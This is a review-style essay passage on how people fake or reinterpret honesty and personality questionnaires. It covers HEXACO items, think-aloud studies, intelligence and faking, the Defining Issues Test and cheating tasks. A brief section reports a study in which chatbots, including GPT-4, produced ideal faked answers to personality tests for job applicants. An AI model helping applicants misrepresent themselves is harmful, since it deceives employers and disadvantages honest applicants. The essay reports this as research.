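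Respondents can also add an exception that the item doesn't mention. The bribery item in the HEXACO questionnaire ends with "even if it were very large", which rules out an exception for large sums. Respondents can still make an exception for a sick child who needs an operation, or for a country where officials depend on bribes to feed their families. Someone who would take the money in those cases, and thinks any decent person would, can therefore strongly agree with the item. One of Crowne and Marlowe's items, about getting into a movie without paying when nobody will see, makes such an exception harder to add because it spells out the tempting circumstances.

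Respondents may judge themselves by a different standard depending on whom they compare themselves with, even when the wording of a question stays the same. An official in a corrupt office, for example, can feel upright compared with his colleagues. UBC Sauder's *HEXACO Personality Inventory (HEXACO PI)* gives a sample Honesty-Humility item about acting very nicely toward a disliked person in order to get something. A car salesman who does this with half his customers can still disagree with the item if he compares himself with other salesmen.

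Finally, people may answer about their principles when the item is meant to measure their conduct. Many honesty items encourage this because they are hypothetical. A student who has never had a job can respond to "I wouldn't use flattery to get a raise or promotion at work" only by saying what she thinks she would do, which is a fair reading of the item. But an employee who flattered his manager last spring is reinterpreting the item if he leaves that out because flattery is "not who I am". Similarly, people may describe themselves at their best. For example, a man who is usually late may call himself punctual because he is on time for important meetings.

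### One record, four scores

To see how much the reading of an item can matter, imagine four people who told the same three lies last year. Each told a friend that a bad haircut suited her, blamed a late train after oversleeping, and praised a disliked colleague's dull presentation just before asking him to swap shifts. They now rate three of the items described earlier on a 1-to-5 scale, as in the HEXACO questionnaire. The items are about telling lies to spare someone's feelings, never covering up mistakes, and acting very nicely to get something. The scorer reverses the ratings for the first and third.

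Ines reads the items literally. She did all three things, so she agrees with the first and third items and strongly disagrees with the second, which says that she never covers up her mistakes.

Jonas interprets the questionnaire charitably, assuming that it is about what he is usually like. One white lie and one excuse in a year do not seem typical of him. He would probably do the same again with the colleague, so he is less sure about that and marks the middle of the scale.

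Kira justifies the compliment about the haircut as kindness, not a lie. She thinks oversleeping was hardly a mistake because nothing went wrong at work, though a slight doubt keeps her from marking a 5. If a colleague had overslept and blamed the train, she would have called it a cover-up. She also tells herself that she would have praised the presentation anyway.

Leo fakes his answers. He knows that all three items describe what he did, but he chooses the answers he thinks a recruiter wants. He marks one item 4 so that his answers don't look too perfect.

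| Respondent | Lies to spare feelings (reversed) | Never covers up mistakes | Acts nicely to get something (reversed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, literal reader | 4 becomes 2 | 1 | 4 becomes 2 | 1.67 |
| Jonas, charitable reader | 2 becomes 4 | 4 | 3 stays 3 | 3.67 |
| Kira, self-justifier | 1 becomes 5 | 4 | 1 becomes 5 | 4.67 |
| Leo, deliberate faker | 1 becomes 5 | 4 | 1 becomes 5 | 4.67 |

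The four people behaved identically, but their scores cover three of the four points on the scale. Kira and Leo gave the same answers, so no method of scoring these three items can distinguish the self-justifier from the faker. Whether Ines or Jonas has the right score depends on how the items were meant. If "never" was meant literally, Ines answered accurately and Jonas was too generous to himself. If the items were meant to measure usual conduct, Jonas was accurate and Ines was too hard on herself.

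Asking about specific acts can reduce reinterpretation, but it doesn't do much to prevent faking. If respondents were asked whether, in the past year, they had given a false reason for being late, Ines, Jonas and Kira should all say yes, because there is little left to interpret. Leo would still say no, because he is faking.

A scrupulous person can even get a lower honesty score than someone who lies far more. Suppose the score depends on how many lies a respondent counts. Ines told three lies and counts all of them. Mona told 40 but thinks so little about most of them that she counts only two, so she looks slightly more honest than Ines. Mona told about 13 times as many lies, but Ines counts 20 times as large a share of hers. The scores reverse like this whenever the ratio between the shares counted is larger than the ratio between the numbers of lies told.

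If people who care about honesty lie less and also count more things as lies, the two tendencies will partly cancel in the score, but they can't usually cancel completely. In Ashton and Lee's research, students' Honesty-Humility self-ratings agreed fairly well with acquaintances' ratings of them. Acquaintances apply their own ideas of what counts as dishonest, so the agreement should have been much lower if scores depended mostly on how strictly each student read the items. Friends may share standards to some extent, but the result still suggests that cases like Ines and Mona are exceptions.

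### What people say while they answer

Researchers cannot tell from a completed questionnaire how the respondent understood it. One way to find out is to ask people to say everything they are thinking as they answer, a method called a think-aloud or verbal protocol. In *Qualitative variations in personality inventories*, Lundmann and Villadsen asked respondents to explain their ratings on a ten-item personality questionnaire. They point out that most studies ignore how individuals understand the items, and that researchers commonly assume everyone understands them in much the same way.

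Holtrop and colleagues asked 46 people to think aloud while completing a lie scale and 12 personality items. Then 175 judges read the items, transcripts of the spoken thoughts and the chosen answers, and rated how honest the person was being. The judges rated answers that count as suspicious on the lie scale as only very slightly less honest than the others, and still somewhat honest overall. People with high total scores on the lie scale did not seem less honest on the personality items.

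An earlier conference paper on the study, *Do "lie scales" measure lying?*, reports that the researchers asked 24 participants to answer honestly and the other 22 to imagine applying for a job as a receptionist in a psychology clinic, with a voucher worth 150 Australian dollars for the most successful applicant. Between three and five judges rated each person. The paper put the gap between suspicious and other answers at about 0.77 points on a five-point scale, which sounds larger than the "very small" effect in the journal article. It found no evidence that the simulated application made people less honest, possibly because the simulation was too weak. Scores on the same 17-item lie scale were highly sensitive to job-application instructions in the studies reported in *The Social Desirability Scale-17 (SDS-17)*.

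These results fit the argument by de Vries and colleagues that people agree with "never" statements in good faith. But the judges rated honesty and did not sort the spoken thoughts into categories such as loose readings and exceptions. A self-deceived respondent who says "Yes, I always help people" sounds just as sincere as one who takes "always" to mean "usually". Participants who intended to lie could also have kept that thought to themselves. The study is good evidence that many improbable claims don't feel like lies to the people who make them, but it can't show how many of these people are reinterpreting the statements.

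Deliberate faking differs from reinterpretation. For *Applicant Faking* (2011), an article in the journal of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, Matthias Ziegler had 50 students think aloud while they completed a personality questionnaire as if they were applying to study psychology. He warned them that an expert would check their answers for faking. About 80% faked slightly, starting from their true answer and shifting it in the favorable direction. The other 20% chose the highest category. One student, considering an item about keeping his things clean and tidy, said "I guess I don't really do that", then decided that he had better mark a 4 to be selected. He was not reinterpreting the item, because he understood it in its ordinary sense and knew that his answer was false.

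Ziegler also found that his participants did not fake every answer. They first judged whether an item mattered for selecting psychology students. If it didn't, they answered honestly or chose the middle category, sometimes to withhold information they thought the selectors did not need. Psychology students and students of other subjects disagreed about what the selectors wanted. The psychology students presented themselves as conscientious and calm, while the others claimed to be open to new experience and more neurotic.

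In *Faking in Self-Report Personality Scales*, Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025) asked 360 students who had just faked a questionnaire to write down what they had done, and sorted the 533 descriptions into 22 general behaviours. Some students imagined how a shy person would answer, some drew on their own experiences, and others avoided extreme answers so as not to look like fakers. The paper also summarises a 2017 study by Hauenstein and colleagues in which people told to make a good impression thought more about what the items meant. Paying closer attention to wording might make it easier to find a convenient interpretation, but these people could equally have been working out which answer looked best.

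All of these participants had been told to fake, so their comments are little help in judging how often real applicants do it. According to the conference paper by Holtrop's team, earlier think-aloud work suggests that fairly honest answering is not unusual when people apply for jobs. Saksvik-Lehouillier reports interviews with eight people who had applied for a real job with management responsibilities. They described their strategies on the personality test, which included "strategic honesty", consistency, and avoiding middle or extreme scores. The phrase "strategic honesty" suggests that applicants see an option between candour and lying, but eight interviews can't show how many people take it.

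The method may also miss reinterpretation. Ziegler found that people turned their judgement into a rating so quickly that their comments revealed almost nothing about that step. Choosing a convenient meaning may be just as quick. If so, respondents would be aware only of the answer that seemed true.

### Answers as self-presentations

Robert Hogan and John Johnson reject the assumption made so far, that every answer is a report, accurate or not, about the respondent. In *The "self-disclosure" and "self-presentation" views of item response dynamics*, Johnson (1981) contrasted the view that people who answer personality items are giving facts about themselves with the view that they are telling others how they want to be regarded. In *7 Social Performance-Scales for the California Psychological Inventory* (1997), he treated answers as speech acts, a philosophers' term for things people do by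 speaking, such as promising or apologising. Strongly agreeing with "I would never accept a bribe" might then be more like taking a vow than making a prediction.

Hogan and Blickle (2013) make the fullest case for this view in *Socioanalytic Theory*. They argue that people reconstruct their memories to fit the story they tell about themselves, so they can't check an item against an exact record of the past. They also argue that growing up is largely a matter of learning to hide selfish urges and behave as adults expect. On their account, most adults answer items according to those norms, while criminals and other rebels answer closer to their real desires. Because they regard a socialised adult's normal behaviour as already a performance, they see almost no way to separate faking from good manners. They reserve "deception" for answers that the respondent's acquaintances would find out of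 character.

If this is right, reinterpreting a question does not make the answer faulty. Kira wants people to see her as honest, and she communicates that accurately in her answers. The important question is whether the people around her also see her as honest.

Hogan and Blickle cite two tests by Johnson and Hogan in support, the first of which measured how consistently people answer. If answers were factual reports, they argue, people with high honesty scores should be the most consistent, whereas if answers are performances, socially skilled people should be. In three samples, the socially skilled were more consistent. But the prediction about honest people seems doubtful. An honest person whose conduct varies should give varying answers, and a literal reader like Ines may look inconsistent because she reports every exception.

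In the other test, students completed a personality questionnaire and responded to six sets of implausible claims, such as "In my own way, I am an intellectual giant", with one set for each of the questionnaire's scales. Two acquaintances also rated each student. Students tended to make the implausible claims that matched their personality scores and their acquaintances' ratings, so they were exaggerating qualities that other people saw in them. This is better evidence for the theory, but it fits equally well with the view that students were reporting real traits in inflated language.

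Hogan and Blickle also rely on a study of real applicants by Joyce Hogan and colleagues. Of 266,582 people who applied for a customer service job, 5,266 were rejected, applied again at least six months later and took the same questionnaire both times. Rejection gave them a reason to improve their scores. On average across five scales, 3.6% of them improved by more than chance would explain, 3.7% got worse, and the rest stayed the same. Hogan and Blickle conclude that the issue of faking is a distraction. But the applicants wanted the job both times, so their scores would also have stayed the same if they had exaggerated equally each time. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, cite two other studies in which applicants' scores rose considerably on a second attempt.

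Tett and Simonet's main objection is about validity. Hogan and Blickle hold that a test score means whatever it predicts. Tett and Simonet reply that prediction is not enough, and give the example of a conscientiousness test for wedding planners. If the test predicts good performance ratings only because some people are skilled at impressing both recruiters and bosses, it measures that skill and does not show whether conscientiousness matters. They also see an implicit bargain in hiring, in which applicants describe themselves truthfully and the employer looks for a good fit. An employer who accepts faking penalises honest applicants.

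This objection is especially serious for honesty. Someone with a reputation for being talkative almost certainly talks a lot, because everyone can hear it, but a successful embezzler may have an excellent reputation for honesty until the theft is discovered. A questionnaire that predicts reputation could therefore work well for extraversion and still miss the people an honesty test is supposed to find. The self-presentation theory plausibly describes what many respondents are doing, but it gives an employer little reason to trust the resulting honesty score.

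### Do intelligent people reinterpret more?

Clever people may be better at reinterpreting moral questions. Reinterpretation requires finding a distinction, such as the one between a lie and a courtesy, and people who are good with words and arguments should find more of them. In the earlier example, they would count a smaller share of their lies.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. An intelligent respondent may see more quickly what an item's author meant, and find it harder to believe a reading that is obviously too convenient. They may also think of more cases that count against them. Even a respondent who can produce an excuse may not need one, since someone who is willing to lie to a recruiter, like Leo, can do so without an excuse.

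There is very little direct evidence on whether intelligence affects how people read moral items. Ziegler included general mental ability in his model of how applicants fake, partly because he reasoned that keeping up a lie takes mental effort, but he offered this as a hypothesis and did not measure the students' ability. Holtrop's team studied whether answers seemed honest, and Röhner's team studied how people fake on instruction, so neither set out to test this. There is more research on whether intelligent people are better at faking, but it can't settle the question, because a good faker needs to know which answer will impress but doesn't need to believe it, as someone who reinterprets the item does.

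A direct test would need participants whose conduct the researchers already know, for example from recordings of them telling small lies in a laboratory. The participants would take an intelligence test, answer honesty items about themselves and explain their answers, then answer the same items about a stranger with an identical record. Anyone who rated themselves as more honest than the stranger would be using a double standard, and the researchers could check whether the gap was larger among the more intelligent participants. The researchers would also have to make the answers anonymous and unpaid, since otherwise a large gap might only mean that the more intelligent participants were better at lying.

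## Strategic answering and the role of intelligence

Tett and Simonet describe faking as a performance that depends on three things:

faking performance = opportunity × motivation × ability

Faking requires opportunity, motivation and ability: the questionnaire has to leave room for a false answer, and the applicant has to want a better score and work out which answers will produce it. Because the three multiply, there is no faking if any one of them is missing. A less skilled applicant can also gain more than a more skilled one by being more motivated. Suppose two applicants have the same opportunity, set at 1. One has an ability of 0.9 and a motivation of 0.2, which gives 0.18. The other has an ability of 0.5 and a motivation of 0.6, which gives 0.30.

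When a job is at stake, it is reasonable to assume that people have the opportunity and motivation to answer an honesty questionnaire strategically. The sceptical argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that dishonest people also have the ability, meaning that they can tell which answers look honest.

### How far scores move

In the simplest experiments on faking, researchers tell one group to answer honestly and another to make the best impression they can. Viswesvaran and Ones pooled such experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis. The groups told to make a good impression scored about 0.48 to 0.65 standard deviations (*d*) higher across the Big Five traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability. A shift of that size would move an average person to between the 68th and 74th percentile of the honest group.

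These participants had permission to lie and nothing to lose by it, whereas real applicants have to decide for themselves how far to go. *The "g" in Faking* (Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues, 2018) reports that real applicants' faking is subtler and depends more on the job. Their largest score increases are medium-sized and occur on conscientiousness and emotional stability, the two traits that best predict job performance.

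Comparing applicants with other people doesn't show whether the applicants really are more conscientious. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, avoided this problem by testing the same 448 applicants to teacher training in Austria twice. The applicants first answered a short Big Five questionnaire in a voluntary online survey that had no bearing on their application, and later answered the same items as part of the admission exam. Their average score for emotional stability rose from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, while their averages for the other four traits rose by 0.11 to 0.14.

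In the paper's table, *d* is 0.92 for emotional stability and 0.19 to 0.33 for the other traits. These figures are the average change divided by the spread of the individual changes, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for instructed faking. Dividing by the spread of the scores themselves gives about 0.77 for emotional stability and 0.2 to 0.3 for the rest. Weissenbacher and colleagues suggest that emotional stability changed most because applicants think employers particularly value it. Another possible explanation is that the other four averages were already above 4 in the voluntary survey and had little room to rise. People who were about to apply may already have been presenting themselves well in that survey, in which case the study understates how much they faked.

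Weissenbacher and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies that tested people under both low and high stakes. When the stakes were high, scores were moderately higher and varied slightly less between people, but they were still far from identical. All of these results concern the Big Five, which has no separate honesty trait.

### Scoring a fake as right or wrong

Most research measures how far people move from their honest answers, which is a poor measure of how well they fake. Someone applying to be a librarian who falsely claims to love loud parties has moved far from the honest answer, but not in a way that helps them get the job. Geiger and colleagues call this distance the extent of faking and distinguish it from faking ability, which they define as success in giving the answers that suit the job. Measuring ability requires a correct answer to compare each response with.

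The researchers took their ideal answers from O\*NET, an American database in which workers rate how important various traits are for their jobs. They then asked 210 people online to imagine applying for their dream job, first as a pilot, then as a television or radio announcer, then as a tour guide. Participants faked two questionnaires for each job, six in all. One questionnaire had 16 items that named and defined a trait, such as cooperation. The other used ordinary first-person statements, and the researchers worked out its ideal answers indirectly, from an earlier study in which 151 people completed both questionnaires honestly.

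They scored each attempt in two ways. Elevation is the gap between the participant's average answer and the average of the ideal profile. Shape is the correlation between the participant's answers and the ideal profile, which shows whether the participant knew which traits matter more. The table below illustrates this with the O\*NET ratings of four traits for tour guides and two invented applicants.

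| Trait | Ideal for a tour guide | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Cooperation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Leadership | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Achievement and effort | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Average | 4.03 | 3.53 | 4.03 |

Nora rates herself half a point too low throughout, but her pattern is perfect, so her shape score is 1. Omar's average is exactly right, but his pattern is almost backwards, so his shape score is −0.81. He presents himself as a driven leader, while guides think being calm and cooperative matters more. An applicant who marked 5 for everything would have no shape score, because identical ratings have no pattern to correlate.

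People were fairly poor at this. On the 16-item questionnaire, the average shape score was 0.59 for the pilot, 0.39 for the tour guide and only 0.14 for the announcer. On the ordinary statements, it was between 0.19 and 0.26. The premise that fakers can tell which answers look good is therefore doubtful for many jobs, at least if "good" means what people in the job consider good. A recruiter may judge the answers differently.

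The best predictor of shape was crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge, which the researchers measured with a general knowledge quiz. Its standardised coefficient was about 0.50, compared with 0.32 for reading emotions in faces and 0.22 for general reasoning. Together the three accounted for 39% of the differences in shape, but none of them predicted elevation. The estimate for knowledge is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.19, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of faking ability were not very reliable. It seems safe to conclude that knowledge helps people fake a job profile, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

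An honesty questionnaire is probably easier to fake than a job profile. Matching a job profile requires higher scores on some traits and lower scores on others, whereas the answers that look best on bribery, fraud and flattery all point in the same direction, which is obvious without special knowledge. The harder decision is how perfect to look, which is closer to elevation, where intelligence made no difference. These are reasons to expect intelligence to matter less for faking honesty than for faking a job profile. There is some contrary evidence in a 2013 study by MacCann, cited by Geiger and colleagues, in which intelligence, especially acquired knowledge, correlated more strongly with faked HEXACO scores than with honest ones. However, the best answer is less obvious for the other five HEXACO traits than for Honesty-Humility.

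Personality tests predict job performance even though applicants fake them. Geiger and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that this may be because intelligent people are better both at faking and at the job, though they stress that they did not test this. If they are right, faking does little to make a test less useful for choosing competent pilots, but it makes the test much less useful for choosing honest cashiers, because the score would favour clever applicants whether or not they steal.

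### Do intelligent applicants fake more?

Researchers can't ask real applicants for their honest answers as a comparison, so Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025), in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, estimated faking from the answers themselves. Their data came from 3,046 applicants for apprenticeships at a German financial organisation, who had taken a 48-item Big Five test and several ability tests.

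In a pilot study, 63 other people took the point of view of a school leaver applying to a bank and rated how desirable each of the seven possible answers to each item would look. The most extreme answer isn't always the best. Earlier research had found that for "I am talkative", for example, an answer near the middle of the scale can look better than either end. The model then treats each choice as the result of several influences. In simplified form:

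chance of choosing an answer ∝ exp(trait + answering style + *b* × desirability of the answer × faking)

Here "answering style" covers habits such as preferring the ends or the middle of the scale, and *b* is how strongly faking affects the item. Desirability runs from 0 to 1, and *b* averaged 1.69. Suppose two applicants differ only in faking, by one standard deviation, and two answers differ in desirability by 0.6. At the average *b*, the odds of choosing the more desirable answer over the other are exp(1.69 × 0.6), or about 2.8, times as high for the applicant who fakes more.

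Estimated faking correlated weakly with intelligence (0.21), mental speed (0.16) and basic arithmetic (0.10). An applicant one standard deviation above average in intelligence would be expected to score about a fifth of a standard deviation above average in faking.

Two checks suggest that the model detected faking. Without the faking term, the Big Five traits correlated with each other at between 0.52 and 0.81, far more than they normally do. Adding that term and the terms for answering style lowered the correlations to between −0.02 and 0.48. Seitz and colleagues also compared 546 applicants who were later hired with 365 apprentices who took the test when nothing depended on it, and the applicants scored higher on faking (*d* = 1.00). But the apprentices were different people, already in the job and more than two years older on average. A larger problem is that people who really have many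 desirable traits will also tend to choose desirable answers throughout the test, and their answers alone cannot fully distinguish them from fakers. Even after the adjustment for faking, intelligence correlated with emotional stability at 0.18, nearly as high as its correlation with faking.

The Austrian study is less open to this objection because it compares people with themselves. Weissenbacher and colleagues measured faking as the amount by which an applicant's exam score exceeded what their earlier score predicted. More intelligent applicants raised their scores slightly more on conscientiousness and emotional stability, with coefficients of about 0.15, but not reliably on the other three traits. Applicants' views of how relevant a trait was to teaching made no difference. Together, all the predictors, including age, gender, personality and how much applicants cared about the exam, explained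 at most 6.7% of the differences in faking on any trait.

Results from interviews differ. In *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, Buehl and Melchers (2017) surveyed 222 people about their past interviews and put 108 others through a simulated one. Personality and attitudes towards faking helped predict who faked. But they found no evidence that faking was more effective for people with higher cognitive ability or better social skills, although interviewees have to invent stories on the spot and defend them against follow-up questions, which should favour quick thinkers. A study with 108 people could easily miss a modest advantage.

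Buehl and Melchers also describe research by Levashina and colleagues on biodata forms, which ask applicants about their past experiences. More able applicants were less likely to fake, but did it more successfully when they tried. Levashina's team suggested that able people rarely need to fake because they have good prospects anyway. That would explain why ability went with more faking in laboratory studies, where everyone was told to fake, and with less in studies of real applicants. The German and Austrian applicants don't fit this explanation, because the more able ones appeared to fake slightly more. The findings may conflict partly because studies differ in what they count as faking. Both of the 2025 studies measured it by how much better the answers looked, so an applicant who told a few effective lies could get a higher faking score than one who told more lies less skillfully.

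Intelligence can also raise a score without any faking. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, describe an exercise from the 2012 round of PISA, an international survey of school students, in which about 250,000 students in 52 countries rated imaginary teachers. One teacher set homework every other day and always returned the answers before exams, while another set it once a week and never returned the answers in time. Students said how far they agreed that each teacher cared about students' learning. Those who gave two teachers the same rating or ranked them the wrong way round scored lower on average in mathematics, reading and problem solving, by about 0.5 to 0.8 of a standard deviation. Confused or careless answers pull a score towards the middle of the scale, so on a test where most people score well above the middle, less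 able people will look a little worse even if everybody is trying to be truthful.

When something is at stake in a written questionnaire, the best guess is that intelligent people gain slightly more from faking. They may also cheat less, in which case their better scores would be partly deserved, but only studies of behaviour can show whether they do.

### A moral test that people were not supposed to be able to fake

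Faking would be much harder if only a morally advanced person could recognise the best answer. The Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest published in 1974, appeared to have this property. It builds on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages in a fixed order. Children begin by thinking about punishment and self-interest. In the middle stages, which Kohlberg called "conventional", people reason from relationships and then from law and social order. In the "postconventional" stages, they judge laws by principles of justice.

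Respondents read a moral dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug for his dying wife. They then rate 12 considerations that might bear on the decision and rank the four most important. The standard score reflects how much weight a person gives to postconventional considerations. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) report in *DIT2* that education accounts for 30 to 50% of the differences in scores in samples of mixed background.

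Kohlberg's theory implies that people understand the stages they have passed through but not the ones ahead, so they should be able to fake a low score but not a high one. In 1975, McGeorge asked people to do both and found this pattern. Hau, in *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, reports that Chinese junior high school students also failed to fake high scores when they pretended to have high principles of justice.

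A year after McGeorge's study, however, Yussen asked people to answer as an average philosopher would, and their scores went up. Rest replied that participants had matched the abstract wording of the postconventional statements to their idea of a philosopher, without seeing why those statements were better. Kunka (1985), in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment*, thinks this reply conflicts with Rest's earlier suggestion that people can recognise higher reasoning as better before they can produce it themselves.

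In 1983, Emler, Renwick and Malone offered a political explanation for why conservatives tend to score lower on the test than liberals, which Kohlberg's followers took as a difference in moral development. They suspected that the postconventional statements just sounded left-wing. They had right-wing, moderate and left-wing participants take the test twice, once as themselves and once as either an extreme conservative or a radical. All three groups raised their postconventional scores to the same level when answering as a radical and lowered them to the same level when answering as a conservative. The right-wing participants could evidently produce the "advanced" answers but had not chosen them when answering as themselves.

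On this view, McGeorge's participants failed to fake good because they disagreed about what was good. A conservative who wants to look moral will pick the answers that conservatives admire. Kunka describes a 1979 study by Meehan, Woll and Abbott that shows the same thing on another test of moral attitudes. When participants imagined applying to a conservative or a liberal organisation, their scores moved in the expected direction. When they were only trying to make a good impression, 12 raised their scores, 8 lowered them and 5 scored the same.

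In one of several replies defending the test, Thornton and Thornton argued that right-wing participants might have picked out radical answers by superficial cues, such as grand, rather vague wording or hints of hostility to the existing order. Kunka accepts that the experiment can't rule this out, but points out that the argument also counts against the test. If people can choose postconventional answers without understanding them, then some liberals presumably do so when answering for themselves, and the test overrates their moral reasoning.

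Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, conceded that changing the instructions can change the scores but held that this gives no direct evidence on the test's validity. This is a reasonable point, since the ages people give in surveys are mostly right even though anybody can lie about their age. Evidence for the test has to come from what scores predict under the ordinary instructions. Rest and colleagues say that these scores predict outcomes such as educational differences and professional decisions beyond what political attitudes, verbal ability and general intelligence can explain. They also report that scores typically correlate with political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.60, which is a large overlap.

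This defence doesn't help an employer or university that wants to use the test for selection. Even if the test works when people answer sincerely, a candidate who knows the selectors' politics can do what Emler's participants did.

Later experiments with accounting students produced conflicting results. Bean, Bernardi and Massey (2001) report in *DIT scores and political ideology* that Fisher and Sweeney found in 1998 that 112 students shifted their scores much as Emler's participants had. In a second study, with 221 students, Fisher and Sweeney told some participants to look for statements designed to represent the highest level of moral judgement. Conservatives given this instruction scored higher than conservatives given the usual one, liberals scored somewhat lower, and the political gap disappeared. This is better evidence than the role-playing studies because the instruction didn't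 mention politics, so participants couldn't simply rely on a stereotype.

Bean and colleagues objected to the way Fisher and Sweeney had sorted students into political groups and ran their own version of the study with 98 students. Political role-playing made no significant difference to scores, and the liberals had not scored higher to begin with. But 98 people divided among three groups is a small sample for detecting a shift. The researchers had also dropped 28 of the original 126 students for failing the test's checks. One check catches people who choose high-sounding but meaningless statements, so it is likely to remove some of those who fake by picking answers for how they sound.

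Most of the evidence suggests that adults can raise their scores when they know whose approval they want or what earns a high score. A vague instruction to look good doesn't give them this information, but people answering an honesty questionnaire usually have it.

### Do manipulative people hide it?

Many people give strikingly unflattering answers when psychologists ask them about lying and manipulation, even though those who lie and manipulate easily have the skill and the motive to conceal it. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a study of more than 37,000 people in which over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant they would suffer too. Some of them were probably joking or not reading carefully, but it is hard to explain so many answers that way.

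Richard Christie and Florence Geis developed the best-known scales of Machiavellianism, a cynical view of other people combined with a willingness to use them. Their Mach IV scale asks people to agree or disagree with 20 statements, such as that it is wise to flatter important people. Agreeing with such statements makes a bad impression, so a low scorer could be either decent or careful. Christie and Geis therefore wrote a forced-choice version, Mach V, which sets a Machiavellian statement beside an unrelated one that sounds about equally good or bad, so that respondents can't improve their image just by rejecting the Machiavellian statement.

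A similar worry applies to questionnaires about psychopathic traits such as callousness, lack of guilt and frequent lying. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Ray and colleagues found that people who reported more of these traits scored slightly lower on measures of faking good and higher on measures of faking bad (exaggerating one's faults or problems). Taken at face value, these findings suggest that psychopathic people don't make themselves look better on questionnaires.

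But the result would look much the same if many of them did. Suppose that, of 100 very callous people, 60 describe themselves frankly and 40 pretend to be kind. The 60 get high psychopathy scores and admit to many small faults on a lie scale. The 40 get low psychopathy scores and claim improbable virtues, so they look like decent people. The two scores then correlate negatively, and none of the successful fakers are among those with high psychopathy scores. A negative correlation would also appear if nobody faked, because callous people truthfully report fewer of the virtues that lie scales ask about. Researchers would need evidence from outside the questionnaire to identify the 40 who faked, such as criminal records or the opinions of people who know them well.

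Manipulative people could also give misleading answers because they don't know what they are like. Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first clinical description of psychopathy, thought that psychopaths were incapable of seeing themselves as others see them, but *What is malevolence?* cites several later studies that found at least some insight. It also describes research by Sharpe and colleagues (2023), who asked people how likeable they found various dark traits. People who had the traits rated them as more likeable than others did, but still below the midpoint of the scale on average.

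Many people with these traits therefore know roughly what they are like and that others disapprove. This makes deliberate concealment more plausible than self-deception, and the same essay cites a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which people high in dark traits tended to hide them. This self-knowledge may also explain why so many are frank in research surveys, where they have little to gain by hiding. Narcissists may be an exception, since many sincerely believe their inflated view of themselves and would repeat it anonymously. These findings don't justify trusting a low Machiavellianism score from a job applicant, who has a reason to hide the trait.

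### Faking with a chatbot

Applicants who take a personality test at home can now ask a chatbot for the answers. In *Can a computer outfake a human?* (2024), Phillips and Robie gave four chatbots a job description and asked them for the ideal responses to personality tests. They compared the results with those of students who had earlier faked the same tests for the same job. GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, did best overall, both on ordinary rating scales and on a forced-choice test. Much stronger models have appeared since. The study did not measure how many applicants use chatbots or whether they follow the advice.

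Chatbots can tell applicants which traits matter in a particular job, which most participants in Geiger's study did not know. Anyone could get a respectable shape score for a radio announcer by asking a chatbot. If people become nearly equal in their ability to fake, intelligence should matter less, and differences in faking will depend mostly on motivation. That would be fairer to less educated applicants who are willing to fake, but worse for honest applicants, who have had some protection until now because many of their rivals guessed wrong.

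## Do questionnaire answers match honest behaviour?

The best evidence so far that honesty scores mean something comes from friends and spouses, who may be wrong about the people they know. A stricter check is to give people a chance to cheat and see whether those with high scores cheat less often. This is hard to arrange, because most people behave well when they think someone is watching. Participants have to gain from lying and believe that nobody can trace the lie to them.

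### How a cheating task works

In a cheating task, people earn money by reporting something that only they have seen. In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig pooled 565 experiments that used die rolls, coin tosses, puzzles that participants score themselves, or games in which one player can mislead another. One common version is the double coin toss from the research on lie scales, in which people get €5 if they report two successes.

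If 40% of a group say "yes", when luck alone would produce 25%, some of them are probably lying. A simple formula estimates how many people in the group were prepared to lie:

cheaters = (reported wins − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here the result is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20, or 20%. To see why, imagine 100 participants, 20 of whom will say "yes" whatever happens. The other 80 report truthfully, and a quarter of them, 20 people, win by luck, so 40 people in total claim a win. Subtracting the expected 25 wins from the 40 claims would give only 15 cheaters, because 5 of the 20 people who always say "yes" really did win.

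Half of the people who claim the prize are honest, but the researchers can't tell which half, which protects each participant. The estimate for the group becomes more precise as the group grows. With 100 participants, the 95% confidence interval around 20% runs from about 7% to 33%, and with 2,500 it runs from about 17% to 23%.

The formula assumes that nobody who wins says "no". Some honest winners may say "no" for fear of looking like cheats, which would make the estimate too low.

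The share of cheaters varies widely between studies. In one of the 16 studies that Heck and colleagues reanalysed, 26.3% of 650 people claimed a prize that they had a 25% chance of winning, so fewer than 2% were prepared to cheat. In another, 74.2% of 472 people claimed to have won 25 American cents on a single coin toss, which puts the share of cheaters at about 48%. Across all 16 studies, the estimated share was 26%.

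Cheating tasks may understate how much people cheat in real-life situations where cheating is easy, because people partly choose which situations they enter. Houdek, Bahník and colleagues (2021), in *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, let participants choose between two similar tasks, only one of which allowed cheating. Those who chose the task that allowed cheating reported more successes than people randomly assigned to it. Jobs that involve handling cash unsupervised may likewise attract people who are more likely than average to steal it.

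### What Honesty-Humility predicts about one person

Honesty-Humility predicted cheating better than any other broad personality trait in the studies that Heck and colleagues reanalysed, with a total of 5,002 responses. The odds of cheating fell by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in Honesty-Humility (odds ratio 0.53). The 95% interval, from 0.47 to 0.60, is narrow for research of this kind.

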